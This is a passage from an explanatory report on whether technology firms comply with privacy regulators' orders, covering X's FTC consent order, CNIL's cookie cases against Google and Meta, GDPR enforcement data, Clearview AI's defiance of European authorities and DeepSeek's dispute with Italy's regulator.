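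Early that month Musk invited journalists to examine internal records about how the previous management had moderated content. According to a February 2024 letter from Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, Musk directed staff to give one of the journalists full access to Twitter's systems. Staff had begun setting up an account with more privileges than an ordinary employee's when long-serving security employees intervened, fearing that it would expose users' private information and violate the order. The journalists did not get direct access, and employees looked things up for them instead.

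Many privacy staff lack the power to stop a product or overrule an executive, but here the order seems to have given them a reason that management found hard to dismiss. The order worked only because some people who knew about it were still at the company. An earlier resignation or a less confident engineer could have changed the outcome. Khan's letter is also the regulator's own account, written to defend its investigation to a hostile congressional committee.

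### The request to end Twitter's order

Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee saw the same investigation as harassment. A staff report in March 2023 accused the FTC of making more than 350 demands of Twitter in under three months after Musk's takeover. That July, X asked a federal court to end the order, and the court refused.

On May 15, 2026, X asked the FTC itself to end the order, or at least to let it expire this year. X Corp.'s *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* (2026) relies on a rule that lets the agency reopen an order if the facts or the law have changed enough, or if the public interest requires it. The FTC (2026) accepted public comments until July 2. No decision had appeared by early December.

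X first argues that it is now a different company. The managers responsible for the misuse have left, and its new assessor, FTI Consulting, found no material noncompliance in its most recent assessment, which covered the two years to May 2025. The advocacy groups reply that the order binds Twitter's successors, so a firm can't escape it by changing owners or staff, and that X built the programme it is praising because the order required it. Their point about successors seems right, because any company could otherwise escape an order by replacing its managers.

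The assessments are harder for outsiders to judge. X says it has "structurally eliminated" the mixing of security data with advertising, but the public copy of the petition omits the passage just before that claim. FTI sampled and tested the company's controls, and the 2022 order required FTI to identify the specific evidence it had examined. But PwC also had to test Facebook's controls, and its reports were also clean.

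X also argues that a court has rejected the basis for the order. In January 2026 a California appeals court held that Twitter's privacy policy disclosed that it used contact details for marketing. The advocacy groups respond that the state's supreme court is reviewing the case, but the review concerns only who may sue. Their stronger argument is that the test under federal law is what a reasonable person would understand when handing over a phone number, and a clause deep in a policy may not change that.

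The most heated argument is about free speech. On December 13, 2022, FTC staff told Twitter to identify every journalist to whom it had given access to internal communications or files and to explain why. X Corp. calls this an attempt to intimidate its new owner. It also cites testimony from David Roque of EY, the accounting firm that was Twitter's assessor until early 2023. Roque said he felt the FTC was trying to influence his conclusions before he had started work.

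The groups reply that the order requires Twitter to identify outsiders who get access to users' data, which is what the FTC asked about. Khan's letter suggests that staff had good reason to ask. Still, the demand named four journalists and covered any internal file, which goes beyond users' data. The testimony about EY raises a separate problem about assessors' independence. A regulator that wants better assessments has to tell assessors what to test, but if it also tells them what to find, their assessment is no more independent than one written to please the client.

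X says the order has cost it close to $17 million since 2022, a little over $4 million a year, and that the work diverts engineers from AI. The advocacy groups call this a foreseeable cost of a settlement that Musk knew about when he bought the company.

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2026), a conservative advocacy group, backs X, calling 20-year orders "draconian" and saying they could be abused to target speech. Twelve states led by Iowa also back X, according to MediaPost's *Musk Petition To Scrap FTC Order Draws Mixed Responses* (2026). But the California Business & Consumer Services Agency (2026) warns that ending the order would look like a political pardon.

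The FTC's recent decisions on ending orders are mixed. In December 2025 it refused to release the surveillance app company SpyPhone from its order, holding that foreseeable changes were not enough to justify release. Later that month it cancelled its order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant, after a review under the president's AI Action Plan, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025). X cites the same plan in its petition.

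### What the orders changed

The clearest effect was legal, because without the earlier orders the FTC could not have obtained penalties of $5 billion and $150 million for these deceptions. The orders also gave the agency the right to demand documents, and gave Twitter's security staff an argument in December 2022.

Solove and Hartzog defend consent orders partly because other companies' lawyers study them, and the timing of Twitter's disclosure gives this some support. The FTC announced in July 2019 that Facebook could no longer use security phone numbers for advertising. Twitter stopped doing so in September and told the public in October. Twitter may have found the problem independently, but Facebook's order could have led it to check its own systems, much as a fine against one paper mill reduced violations at neighbouring mills.

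The first orders did not make either company detect or stop the conduct quickly. Journalists and a whistleblower exposed Facebook's conduct, and Twitter disclosed its own after six years. Neither order removed the commercial reason for using more data than people expected. Repair was also weak, since Twitter's users received only a notice, while the FTC has made other firms delete models built on improperly obtained data.

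The 2022 order still has gaps in areas where Twitter had already broken its promises. It bans advertising with security phone numbers outright only if they were collected before the order took effect. For newer numbers, X must be honest about how it uses them. The order's definition of protected information also excludes anything a user means to make public. X has used hundreds of millions of posts to train its AI models, according to Check My Ads, and most of those posts were public.

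## What do European privacy records show about whether orders are followed?

European corrective orders are usually narrower than the 20-year orders that bound Facebook and Twitter. The authority sets a deadline, often a few months, and may attach a periodic penalty, then closes the case once it is satisfied that the firm has complied. European authorities publish much more about the fines they impose than about whether firms obey their orders.

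### How many cases end in a fine or an order

GDPR fines had reached €7.1 billion by 10 January 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey 2026* (2026). But noyb, a privacy campaign group that files many complaints itself, analysed European Data Protection Board (EDPB) statistics and reported in *Data Protection Day* (2025) that only 1.3% of cases between 2018 and 2023 led to a fine. Slovakia had the highest share, at 6.84%, while France's was 0.10% and the Netherlands' was 0.03%.

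A low share of complaints ending in fines does not prove that enforcement is weak, because some complaints are mistaken and some firms fix the problem after a phone call. noyb contrasts the 378 fines that Spain's privacy authority issued in 2022 with the country's 3.7 million speeding tickets, but speeding is easier to prove than a privacy violation because a camera can record it.

The number of fines is also a poor guide to their size. Slovakia issued 542 fines in 2025 worth €468,953 in total, about €865 each, while Ireland issued four worth nearly €531 million, according to Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB 2025 Report Signals Shift Toward Simpler GDPR Compliance*. The Dutch authority, which had the lowest share in noyb's analysis, fined Uber nearly €825 million in August 2026 over automated decisions about its drivers.

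France publishes enough data to follow cases a little further. Its privacy authority, CNIL, received 20,150 complaints and carried out 323 investigations in 2025, according to its *Annual report*. It issued 143 compliance orders, which set a deadline without imposing a fine, and 78 fines, 27 of which came with an order backed by a periodic penalty. That makes 170 corrective orders, or about one for every 119 complaints.

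CNIL's *Sanctions and corrective measures* (2026) reports 78 fines for the year, totalling €486.8 million. Fines of €325 million for Google and €150 million for the fashion retailer Shein made up nearly 98% of the total, and the other 76 averaged about €156,000. The number of fines is uncertain, since Hayes Solicitors' summary of the EDPB's report gives 84 for France.

### What authorities publish about compliance

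CNIL's summary for 2025 does not state how many of the 143 organisations complied with their orders. It reports three decisions to collect a penalty from an organisation that had disobeyed an order. Three out of 27 is not a failure rate, because the three probably disobeyed orders from earlier years. The count of three also excludes any firm whose disobedience CNIL did not discover.

CNIL announces when it closes an order in a case it has made public. The table shows four recent examples, from CNIL's *Sanctions*, its *Closure of the injunction issued against ORANGE* (2025) and its announcement about KASPR, a company that sells business contact details.

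| Organisation | Subject of the order | Order issued | Order closed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | Ads in email inboxes; cookies after users withdrew consent | November 2024 | September 2025 | 10 months |
| KASPR | Collecting people's contact details from the web | December 2024 | March 2026 | 15 months |
| Google | Ads in Gmail; cookies when users create an account | September 2025 | September 2026 | nearly 13 months |
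| France Travail, the public employment agency | Security of job seekers' data | January 2026 | September 2026 | 8 months |

These dates show when CNIL closed each case, so the organisations may have made the changes months earlier. France Travail paid no penalty because CNIL found that it had come into compliance. A closure is better evidence than a firm's own report because the authority must be satisfied first, but it does not show whether the fix lasted. The sample is also small. CNIL made only ten of its 83 sanctions in 2025 public, so outsiders cannot follow what happened after most of the others.

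The EDPB's figures mostly measure what authorities do. The EDPB reports that in 2025 authorities opened 414 cross-border cases and reached 572 final decisions under the system of lead authorities. An earlier EDPB overview, prepared for the European Parliament, covered the corrective powers authorities had used, the appeals against fines and how long cases took to decide. None of these figures shows whether a firm changed its product.

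The UK, which kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, has a more direct method. Its Information Commissioner's Office can return after an audit to see how many of its recommendations an organisation has carried out. But most of these audits are voluntary, so the results are a poor guide to how a company behaves after fighting an order.

Researchers have faced the same gaps. *The GDPR Enforcement Fines at Glance* (Ruohonen and Hjerppe, 2020) studied fines using a law firm's collection because the EU had no common database of national decisions at the time. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR's (In-)Effectiveness* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) reviewed research up to March 2022 and found that the evidence was scattered and that official reviews of the law relied on partial statistics, such as counts of cases and surveys of public awareness.

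noyb has also tracked its own complaints. Authorities had decided only 84 of its 848 complaints when it wrote another *Data Protection Day* post, and most of those 84 ended because the company had remedied the breach. Some firms evidently fix a problem once somebody complains. However, noyb also objects that Austria's authority closes large numbers of cases because the company has "allegedly" solved the problem.

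### How Google and Facebook changed their cookie banners

Because there are so few statistics, individual cases are more informative. One of the clearest successes concerns cookies, the small files that websites store on people's devices, often to track them for advertising. EU law requires consent for cookies that a site does not need in order to work. France enforces this rule through a law separate from the GDPR, so CNIL could act against Google and Facebook itself instead of leaving them to Ireland, their lead authority under the GDPR.

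In January 2022 CNIL announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook because google.fr, youtube.com and facebook.com let people accept cookies with one click but required several to refuse them. CNIL ordered both companies to make refusing as easy as accepting within three months, or pay €100,000 for each day of delay. Deceptive Design's *Cookies* (2025) summarises the case.

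In April 2022 Google announced a new banner for Europe with a button to reject all tracking cookies (The Verge, *Google gives Europe a ‘reject all’ button for tracking cookies after fines*). Facebook's owner, Meta, made similar changes, including outside France. So a French order changed what people saw in other countries.

The wording of the order probably did more to make Google comply than the periodic penalty, which was trivial for a company of its size. The order described a result that an official could check by opening the page and counting the clicks. CNIL had also fined Google €100 million over cookies in December 2020, so the company had reason to expect that the next fine would be larger.

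CNIL did fine Google €325 million on 1 September 2025, though for different conduct. Google had not obtained valid consent to advertising cookies from people creating accounts, partly because it had not told them clearly enough what they were agreeing to. It had also placed advertisements that looked like emails among the messages in Gmail, as CNIL's *Cookies and advertisements inserted between emails* (2025) explains. More than 53 million people had seen them, according to PPC Land's *Google fined €325 million by French regulator for Gmail ads*. Google had redesigned the advertisements in April 2023, but CNIL judged the change insufficient.

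This was Google's third French fine involving cookies in less than five years. Google had fixed the banner, but it did not apply the order's underlying principle, that people should have a fair and informed choice, to its other products. Under the deterrence model, it also had little reason to hurry, because CNIL took three years to decide the complaint noyb filed in August 2022. The CNIL (2025) decision lists the exchanges that took up the final year, including three rounds of written arguments from Google.

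The 2025 order gave Google six months to stop showing the advertisements without consent and to obtain valid consent for the cookies, again with a penalty of €100,000 a day, according to noyb. CNIL closed the order in September 2026.

### How Meta kept its personalised advertising

Meta's record on personalised advertising is very different. The GDPR allows a company to use personal data only on one of six legal grounds, including the person's consent, the need to carry out a contract with that person, and a legitimate interest of the company that the person's own interests do not outweigh. On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect, noyb complained that Facebook and Instagram were forcing people to accept personalised advertising by writing it into their terms of service. Meta argued that the advertising was part of the contract.

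| Decision | Meta's response |
|---|---|
| December 2022: after a binding EDPB vote, Ireland's Data Protection Commission rejects the contract ground, fines Meta €390 million and gives it three months to comply | April 2023: Meta claims a legitimate interest and lets people object |
| July 2023: the EU's Court of Justice rules that Facebook cannot rely on legitimate interest for personalised advertising without consent, and Norway temporarily bans the practice | August 2023: Meta announces that it intends to ask for consent |
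| October–November 2023: the EDPB requires a ban on both earlier grounds across the European Economic Area, and Ireland imposes it | November 2023: Meta offers a choice between personalised ads and a subscription from €9.99 a month |
| April 2024: the EDPB concludes that large platforms usually cannot obtain valid consent by offering only these two options | November 2024: Meta cuts the price and adds a free version with less personalised ads |
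| April 2025: the European Commission fines Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, a law for the largest platforms, over the choice it offered from March to November 2024 | December 2025: Meta agrees to offer a new choice from January 2026 |

The last decision came from a different regulator applying a different law. In December 2025 the Commission said that the new choice would let people share all their data for fully personalised ads or share less and see ads with limited personalisation. The Commission planned to collect evidence on how this worked.

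Meta relied on the contract ground for almost five years. Spread over that time, the €390 million fine comes to about €80 million a year, a tiny share of what Meta earned from advertising in Europe. The order that came with the fine required Meta to bring its use of data into compliance but did not tell it to stop personalised advertising, so Meta could look for another legal ground.

Meta has a reasonable defence for first relying on the contract ground. Ireland's commission, its lead authority, had proposed to accept that ground and changed its decision only after other authorities objected and the EDPB overruled it, so Meta wasn't simply defying regulators. The move to legitimate interest is harder to defend, because it lasted only seven months and kept the advertising running.

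Each rejection made some difference to users. In 2018 they had to accept the advertising or leave. By 2023 they could object to it, then pay to avoid it, and from late 2024 they could see less-personalised ads for free. These changes did more than relabel the same practice, but they didn't amount to remediation. They took more than six years, whereas Google added its reject button in about three months.

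Meta also went to court. The EDPB was a party to 15 cases before the EU courts in 2025, and Meta or its subsidiary WhatsApp had brought nine of them, according to the EDPB's *Clarity in action* (2026). One challenged the 2024 opinion on choosing between consent and payment. The EU's General Court dismissed that case, and Meta appealed.

### What happened when somebody pointed out a specific fault

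These cases involve two of the world's richest companies. Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2020) studied ordinary organisations in a randomised experiment on German websites, reported in *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*. They scanned about 1.3 million sites and found that 12.7% used Google Analytics, a tool for studying visitors, without the setting that shortens visitors' IP addresses before Google stores them. A German court had ruled that leaving the setting off broke the GDPR.

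The researchers selected 4,754 of the faulty sites, run by 4,594 owners. A control group received no message. In July 2019 the other owners received an email or a letter from a private citizen, a computer science group or a law group. Some messages described the fault only as a privacy problem, some added that it violated the GDPR, and some also mentioned possible fines. Every message linked to a free tool for checking the site. Owners who had not fixed the fault got a reminder a month later.

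By the end of the study, 56.6% of the owners who got a message had fixed the fault, compared with 9.2% of the control group. The most effective combination was a letter from the law group that mentioned fines, after which 76.3% of owners fixed the fault, compared with 33.9% after an email from the computer scientists about privacy. Before the reminders, about 30% of owners had fixed the fault after a privacy message, 43% after one that mentioned the GDPR and 50% after one that also mentioned fines.

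Most of the fixes also lasted. When Maass and colleagues scanned the sites again seven months later, only 78 of the 2,224 compliant ones, or 3.5%, had gone back to breaking the rule. Among the owners who complied after a message, 36% had removed Google Analytics altogether, which was more than the law required. In a survey after the experiment, 19.5% of respondents said they had not known their site used the tool.

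These results look much better than those of the Dutch web shops, even though the German senders had no power to punish anyone. The German messages identified a fault on the recipient's own site and offered a way to test the repair, while the Dutch letter explained the rules in general. Specific information may have mattered more than official authority, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

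The researchers accidentally ran a small test of escalation when they sent the version that mentioned fines as the reminder to everyone who had received a letter from the law group. Among owners who had been warned about fines from the start, 45% then fixed the fault, compared with about 30% of those whose first letter had been milder. The enforcement pyramid predicts the opposite. Maass and colleagues had no firm explanation, but suggested that some people recognised the letterhead and didn't read the second letter. This part of the study had no proper comparison group, so it's weak evidence against escalation.

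The researchers deliberately chose a fault that was easy to fix and that owners had no reason to keep. Their results show what firms do when the only obstacles are ignorance and inattention. They are much weaker evidence of what a company would do if its income depended on the practice.

noyb tried a similar approach on a more valuable target. In May 2021 it sent draft complaints about misleading cookie banners to more than 500 companies and gave them a month to change. In August it reported that they had fixed 42% of the violations, but that 82% of the companies had not fully stopped breaking the law. It then filed formal complaints against 422 of them. Most companies, in other words, had made a partial fix at best, even with a complaint already written.

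### What scans of thousands of banners found

Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026) tracked these changes over a longer period in *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*. They used web archives to reconstruct 11,364 European websites at 25 points between 2018 and 2024, and used software to search each page for a cookie banner and a way to refuse. Among the 2,479 sites that had a banner throughout, the share offering both an accept and a reject option rose from 2.94% to 30.66%.

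The timing suggests that enforcement against the largest companies affected others. In France, 16% more sites had a reject option by March 2022, just after CNIL announced its fines against Google and Facebook, and a further 22% by September. The data show no similar rise after CNIL published its recommendation on cookies in 2020, or when its grace period for compliance ended in 2021. Fines against paper mills in the United States had a similar effect on neighbouring mills.

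The same thing seems to have happened with noyb's complaints, which targeted sites using banners made by OneTrust. Dimova and colleagues found that the share of OneTrust banners with a reject option rose from 33% in March 2021 to 47% in December 2022. OneTrust does not seem to have caused the change, since suppliers like it barely responded to enforcement and sites that built their own banners improved at about the same time. A supplier could have changed all its customers' banners at once, so regulators may be missing an opportunity by dealing only with the sites.

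Comparisons between countries are harder to interpret. Reject options were more common where authorities had brought more cookie cases (a correlation of 0.42), and the correlation with published guidance was stronger (0.62). Denmark had the highest share in 2024, about 61%, with 15 cases on record and no recorded fines. Slovakia reached 43% with no recorded cookie cases or guidance. Companies there may have copied practices from elsewhere, perhaps from websites in neighbouring countries. Countries that take privacy seriously may also have both more active regulators and more careful websites, so the correlations may exaggerate the regulators' influence.

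The study has other limitations. Its software missed about half of the banners, and it looked for a reject option anywhere in the banner, including behind a second click, which CNIL does not accept. One of the researchers works for CNIL. These limitations are unlikely to have produced a tenfold rise, but the shares are approximate.

More reject buttons also don't prove that websites stopped tracking the people who used them. On 22 October 2026, CNIL fined two companies in the group behind Fnac, a French retailer, €7 million. *CNIL fines Fnac €7m after its app tracked users who refused consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the retailer's app had 37,400 users a day and kept sending data after they refused. CNIL's *Cookies and mobile application* explains that the tracker recorded people's browsing history to recommend products and train the recommendation algorithm. An archive scan would have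 counted this app as a success if it had a reject button. CNIL gave the companies a month to comply, after which they would owe €10,000 a day.

Once refusing tracking became easy, some websites started charging for it, as Meta did with its subscription. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) found these "cookie paywalls", which make visitors accept tracking or pay, on 6.3% of EU websites. The first study of the practice had found them on 0.7% of its sample. The samples differ, so the growth may be smaller than it looks.

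### Why some fixes happen and others don't

The cases suggest that companies fix what people can see and what an order describes precisely, but keep using the data under a new justification. Google and Meta added a reject option, but Meta kept its personalised advertising for years by changing the legal ground. This makes sense because an authority can check for a button in seconds and a company without one has no good excuse, while a company with good lawyers can usually find another legal ground.

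Meta also had more money to lose by complying. A reject button reduces the number of people a website can track, but the website can carry on, whereas losing personalised advertising would have threatened most of Meta's income in Europe. It is therefore difficult to tell from these two cases whether Meta resisted because the order was vague or because so much money was at stake.

Compliance seems to depend on whether the regulator can test the result. The German experiment shows that the public doesn't need to be able to see it. Visitors couldn't tell whether a site had shortened their IP addresses, yet more than half of the owners who got a message fixed the setting. Software could detect the fault from outside with certainty, and the owners knew it. Similarly, part of CNIL's order against Orange concerned cookies that its website went on using after people had withdrawn their consent. Most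 visitors would never notice this, but an inspector can see it by recording a browser's traffic. CNIL closed that order after ten months.

The order against KASPR is a harder test, because it concerned the data on which the whole business rested. According to CNIL's *Aspiration de données*, the company sells a browser extension that gives customers the professional contact details of people whose LinkedIn profiles they visit. It built its database from LinkedIn and other websites. CNIL fined it €240,000 in December 2024 and ordered it to change how it collected and kept the data. CNIL closed the order in March 2026, which is evidence that companies don't only fix buttons.

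The fix may be weaker than the closure suggests, since outsiders can't inspect the database. But defying an order was also harder for KASPR than for Meta. KASPR is a small French company, so the authority that investigated it could also order it to change and check the result, without needing a lead authority in another country or a vote of the EDPB. Location matters too, as Clearview AI, an American company that built its face-search database by similar means, has refused to comply with European orders.

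## What happens when a firm refuses, goes to court or is out of reach?

Clearview AI sells a search engine for faces. Its software copies every image on public web pages that shows a face and turns each face into a set of numbers. A client, usually a police force, uploads a photo of a stranger and gets back other pictures of that person, with links to the pages where they appeared. The company started in 2017 and worked largely out of public view until the New York Times exposed it in January 2020.

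### Seven European decisions

Since 2021, seven European authorities have ruled against the company. The table combines the list in Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří* with accounts by noyb and the authorities.

| Authority | Year | Decision | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg | 2021 | Clearview wrongly refused to erase data | None |
| Italy | 2022 | Ban and deletion order | €20m |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | Order to stop and delete | £7.5m |
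| Greece | 2022 | Ban and deletion order, which the authority could not deliver to the company | €20m |
| France | 2022 | Order to stop and delete | €20m, plus a €5.2m penalty in 2023 |
| Austria | 2023 | Processing ruled unlawful | None |
| Netherlands | 2024 | Four orders, with penalties of up to €5.1m | €30.5m |

Without the British fine and the possible Dutch penalties, these sums come to €95.7 million, nearly three-quarters of Clearview's value in early 2021, which press reports put at €130 million. But noyb reported in October 2025 that the EU authorities had found no way to enforce their decisions. Clearview has no office in the EU, and American courts generally don't enforce other countries' fines. In the deterrence formula, the fines were large and certain, but the chance of collecting them was close to zero.

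The company's database meanwhile kept growing, from about 20 billion images when France fined it in October 2022 to more than 60 billion by May 2025.

### How the French order failed

CNIL took nearly every step available to it. It sent Clearview a questionnaire in October 2020 and got a partial reply. In November 2021 it ordered the company to comply within two months, and then sent two reminders. Clearview did not answer the order or the reminders, submitted no defence and did not attend the hearing. CNIL's *Restricted Committee Deliberation No. SAN-2022-019 of 17 October 2022 concerning CLEARVIEW AI* (2022) records that one woman who asked Clearview for her data got an incomplete answer after seven letters and more than four months. Another person asked the company to erase their data and got no reply.

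In October 2022 CNIL imposed the €20 million fine and ordered Clearview to stop collecting data on people in France without a legal ground and to delete what it held. The company had two months to comply, after which it would owe €100,000 for each day it was late. It sent no proof of compliance, so in April 2023 CNIL demanded €5.2 million, according to the EDPB's *Facial recognition*.

That sum equals 52 days of the penalty at the full rate. If the penalty had kept running since late December 2022, it would have reached about €145 million by now, more than the company's reported value in 2021. A periodic penalty works on a firm that expects to pay eventually, and Clearview had no reason to expect that.

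The GDPR's system of lead authorities did not help either, because it applies only to firms with an establishment in the EU. Each national authority had to investigate Clearview separately and could issue orders only for its own territory. The law requires foreign firms like Clearview to appoint a representative in the EU, who could at least receive the authorities' letters, but Clearview has not appointed one.

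### Clearview's legal position

After the Dutch fine, Clearview's chief legal officer, Jack Mulcaire, told TNW (2024) that the company had no place of business or customers in the EU and did nothing else that would bring it under the GDPR. He called the decision "unlawful, devoid of due process and is unenforceable". The due process complaint is weak because the Dutch authority said Clearview had never objected to the decision and had therefore lost the right to appeal.

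Whether the law applies is a harder question. The GDPR covers a company outside the EU if it offers goods or services to people there, or if its use of data is "related to" monitoring their behaviour. Clearview says it does not monitor anyone. CNIL replied that a search result brings together a person's photos and the pages they came from, which can reveal their habits, opinions and location, and that repeating the search shows how these change. But CNIL also quoted EDPB guidance under which collecting data online does not automatically count as monitoring, so the outcome depends on what the data is for.

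The United Kingdom is the only European country where Clearview has argued this in court, and at first it won. In 2023 a tribunal ruled that the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had no jurisdiction. The ICO appealed, and in October 2025 a higher tribunal reversed the ruling. The official summary, the Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025), sets out three findings:

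- "Monitoring" includes automatic collection and sorting of data that somebody may later use to profile people. No human has to be watching.
- A company's processing can be "related to" monitoring that its clients carry out, so Clearview can't avoid the law by pointing out that the police do the searching.
- The GDPR's exclusion for activities outside EU law covers only matters that EU countries have kept for themselves. It doesn't cover a private company because its clients are foreign police forces.

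The tribunal sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide whether Clearview had broken the law, but Clearview first got permission to appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026 and had not published a judgment by early December. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, describes the arguments through a filing by Privacy International, a campaign group supporting the ICO. The group argues that Clearview must lose if the judges find that the company itself monitors behaviour, because it claims no exemption for its own activities.

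Even if the ICO wins, the tribunal still has to rule on a fine that is more than four years old. Clearview argues that the deletion order that came with the fine could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). After the French fine, Clearview's chief executive at the time said that nobody could tell from a photo whether a person lived in France. If that is true, the company could obey a national deletion order only by deleting far more data than the order covers.

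American courts have had more effect, because Clearview's staff and assets are in the United States. In 2022 it settled a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union and agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private companies in the country. In a separate class action, the two sides agreed a settlement that would have given the people in the database a claim on 23% of the company's value. *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn't represent everyone involved, judges say* (Bilyk, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court threw it out in July, partly because the judges thought the lawyers had designed it to preserve their chance of a large fee.

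### How DeepSeek left Italy without quite leaving

The Chinese company DeepSeek also told a European regulator that the GDPR did not apply to it. On 28 January 2025, as DeepSeek's chatbot was becoming popular worldwide, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the company how it used Italians' data. DeepSeek answered the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, had no plans to, and had removed its app from Italian app stores.

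The Garante checked and found that the app was gone from Apple's and Google's stores, but that the website still worked and people who had already registered could log in (*Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025*, 2025). It concluded that DeepSeek was offering its service to people in Italy, which is enough for the GDPR to apply. It listed several breaches, including a privacy policy available only in English and the lack of an EU representative, and banned DeepSeek from using the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect.

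After the ban, people who had installed the app could still use it, and the website stayed online, according to Longo's *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*. The Garante wrote to an association of internet providers to point out the breach, but it couldn't order them to block the site. Italian law lets authorities block pirated football streams and illegal betting sites, but no equivalent law existed for privacy. Longo reports that the Garante was considering asking parliament for one.

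Italy's competition authority had an easier time with the same company. It had objected that DeepSeek did not clearly warn users that its chatbot could make things up. In December 2025, less than a year after DeepSeek denied any plans to enter the Italian market, the authority accepted binding commitments from the company. TNW's *Italy's antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI* lists these as warnings in Italian inside the chat, translated documents, staff training and investment in reducing made-up answers. DeepSeek had 120 days to report on compliance or risk a fine of up to about $11.6 million.

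DeepSeek probably responded differently to the two authorities because they wanted different things. Adding warnings costs little and lets the service continue, whereas the Garante wanted DeepSeek to stop using Italians' data, which a chatbot cannot do while it is answering them. DeepSeek may also have changed its mind about the Italian market in the meantime. The promised warnings would not address the Garante's complaint.

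### What can reach an absent firm

A regulator has power over an absent firm only through something the firm or its managers still want from the regulator's country. A consumer app, for example, needs to be in Apple's and Google's app stores, and both companies have large European businesses to protect. In June 2025 Berlin's privacy authority reported DeepSeek's app to them as illegal content under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Removing an app stops new downloads but, as the Italian case showed, does not affect existing users or the website.

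Network blocking would close that gap, but it needs a legal basis, and determined users can get around it with software that hides their location. Blocking is also riskier for the public than a fine, because a mistaken block cuts people off from a lawful service. It would be useless against Clearview, because the people in its database never visit its site.

Payment services could cut off a company that sells subscriptions. The United States does this to illegal gambling sites by requiring banks and card networks to block payments to them. Blocking payments would put little pressure on DeepSeek, whose chatbot is free, or on Clearview, which says it has no customers in the EU.

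Regulators can also act against a firm's customers. Sweden's privacy authority fined the Swedish police in 2021 for using Clearview. When the Dutch authority announced its fine against Clearview, its chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, warned that using the service was illegal, as Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands' DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million and may impose penalties* reports. If Clearview is right that it no longer has EU customers, acting against customers may have worked better than all the fines against the company. This approach reduces searches by European police, but European faces stay in the database, and police elsewhere can still search for them.

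The remaining option is to pursue the managers personally. The Dutch authority said it would investigate whether it could hold Clearview's directors liable. On 28 October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers. The GDPR allows EU countries to create criminal penalties, and Austria has done so for some breaches. Managers could go to prison if convicted. Prosecutors can also use cross-border procedures that privacy authorities lack, and noyb's founder, Max Schrems, said European police already use such procedures for stolen bikes.

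PPC Land's headline, *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail*, is overstated, because a complaint is only a request for prosecutors to act. More than a year later, no charges have become public. But an arrest warrant could restrict where an executive travels, which matters to that person even if the company has nothing to lose in Europe. Personal liability is the harshest of these measures, and there is a good argument for using it only after a court has confirmed that the law applies.

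### Firms that stay and litigate

Most large technology companies can't ignore European regulators, because they have offices, staff and billions of euros in revenue in Europe. They go to court instead, and in Ireland a fine can stay unpaid for years during the case. A company has 28 days to appeal against a Data Protection Commission decision, and the fine isn't due until the courts have dealt with the appeal. Even if nobody appeals, the commission has to ask a court to confirm the fine before it can collect. By the start of 2026 it had imposed more than €4 billion in fines and collected roughly €20 million, or about 0.5%. In September 2026 it also fined Google €403 million, according to Euronews' *Another Big Tech fine* (2026).

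The companies may still have to pay, since most of the money depends on a few large appeals that the commission may win. But delay benefits them even if they lose. If a company could earn 5% a year on its money, paying €403 million five years late would be equivalent to paying about €316 million on time. The €87 million difference would cover a lot of legal work.

Still, firms need to be able to appeal. A privacy authority typically investigates a firm, decides whether it is guilty and sets the fine, so a court may be the first independent body to examine the case. Authorities get things wrong, and courts have reduced or annulled their fines, including Italy's €15 million fine against OpenAI. Court rulings can also improve later orders, as happened after the FTC lost to LabMD. Because Clearview appealed against the ICO instead of ignoring it, as it had ignored CNIL, the ICO now has a detailed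 ruling on what counts as monitoring.

The delay does less damage if the practice stops during the appeal. Courts can usually suspend an order, and they have good reason to if complying would do permanent harm, as Clearview says deletion would. But they could leave in force the parts that a firm can reverse later, for instance by letting a company keep its existing data until the appeal ends but forbidding it to collect more.

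### X's fine under the Digital Services Act

X, formerly Twitter, shows that a firm can make changes while fighting a fine. In December 2025 the European Commission fined it €120 million, the first fine under the DSA, for three breaches. X sold its blue "verified" badge without properly checking who the buyers were, which could mislead users. Its public archive of advertisements lacked required information, such as who had paid for them. It also obstructed researchers' access to public data. The Commission set separate deadlines for X to propose how it would fix these problems and threatened periodic penalties if it did not comply.

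X challenged the Commission's decision in the EU's General Court. Unlike an appeal in Ireland, this does not let a company hold on to the fine for free, because the Commission normally requires a provisional payment or a bank guarantee. The decision also stays in force unless the court suspends it. X therefore had to work on the problems while arguing that it had done nothing wrong, and in July 2026 the Commission accepted its corrective measures. The US government backed X's challenge in September.

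That support makes it politically harder to enforce the law against American companies. Even so, a regulator can answer an argument in court more easily than a threat of tariffs, and the repairs can go ahead while the case continues. If X wins, it can recover the €120 million and could drop the changes it made only because of the decision.

Accepting the measures is an early step, and the Commission still has to check whether X carries them out properly. Outsiders can help, since anyone can look up an advertisement in the archive to see whether it names the buyer, and researchers can apply for data and report whether they get it.

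## What have firms changed when regulators acted against AI products?

X changed parts of its platform while it contested its fine under the Digital Services Act. Some AI companies have changed products even earlier, within days or weeks of a regulator's first step and long before any final decision. These products include OpenAI's ChatGPT, the companion app Replika, and xAI's chatbot Grok, which people can use inside X.

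### How ChatGPT returned to Italy in four weeks

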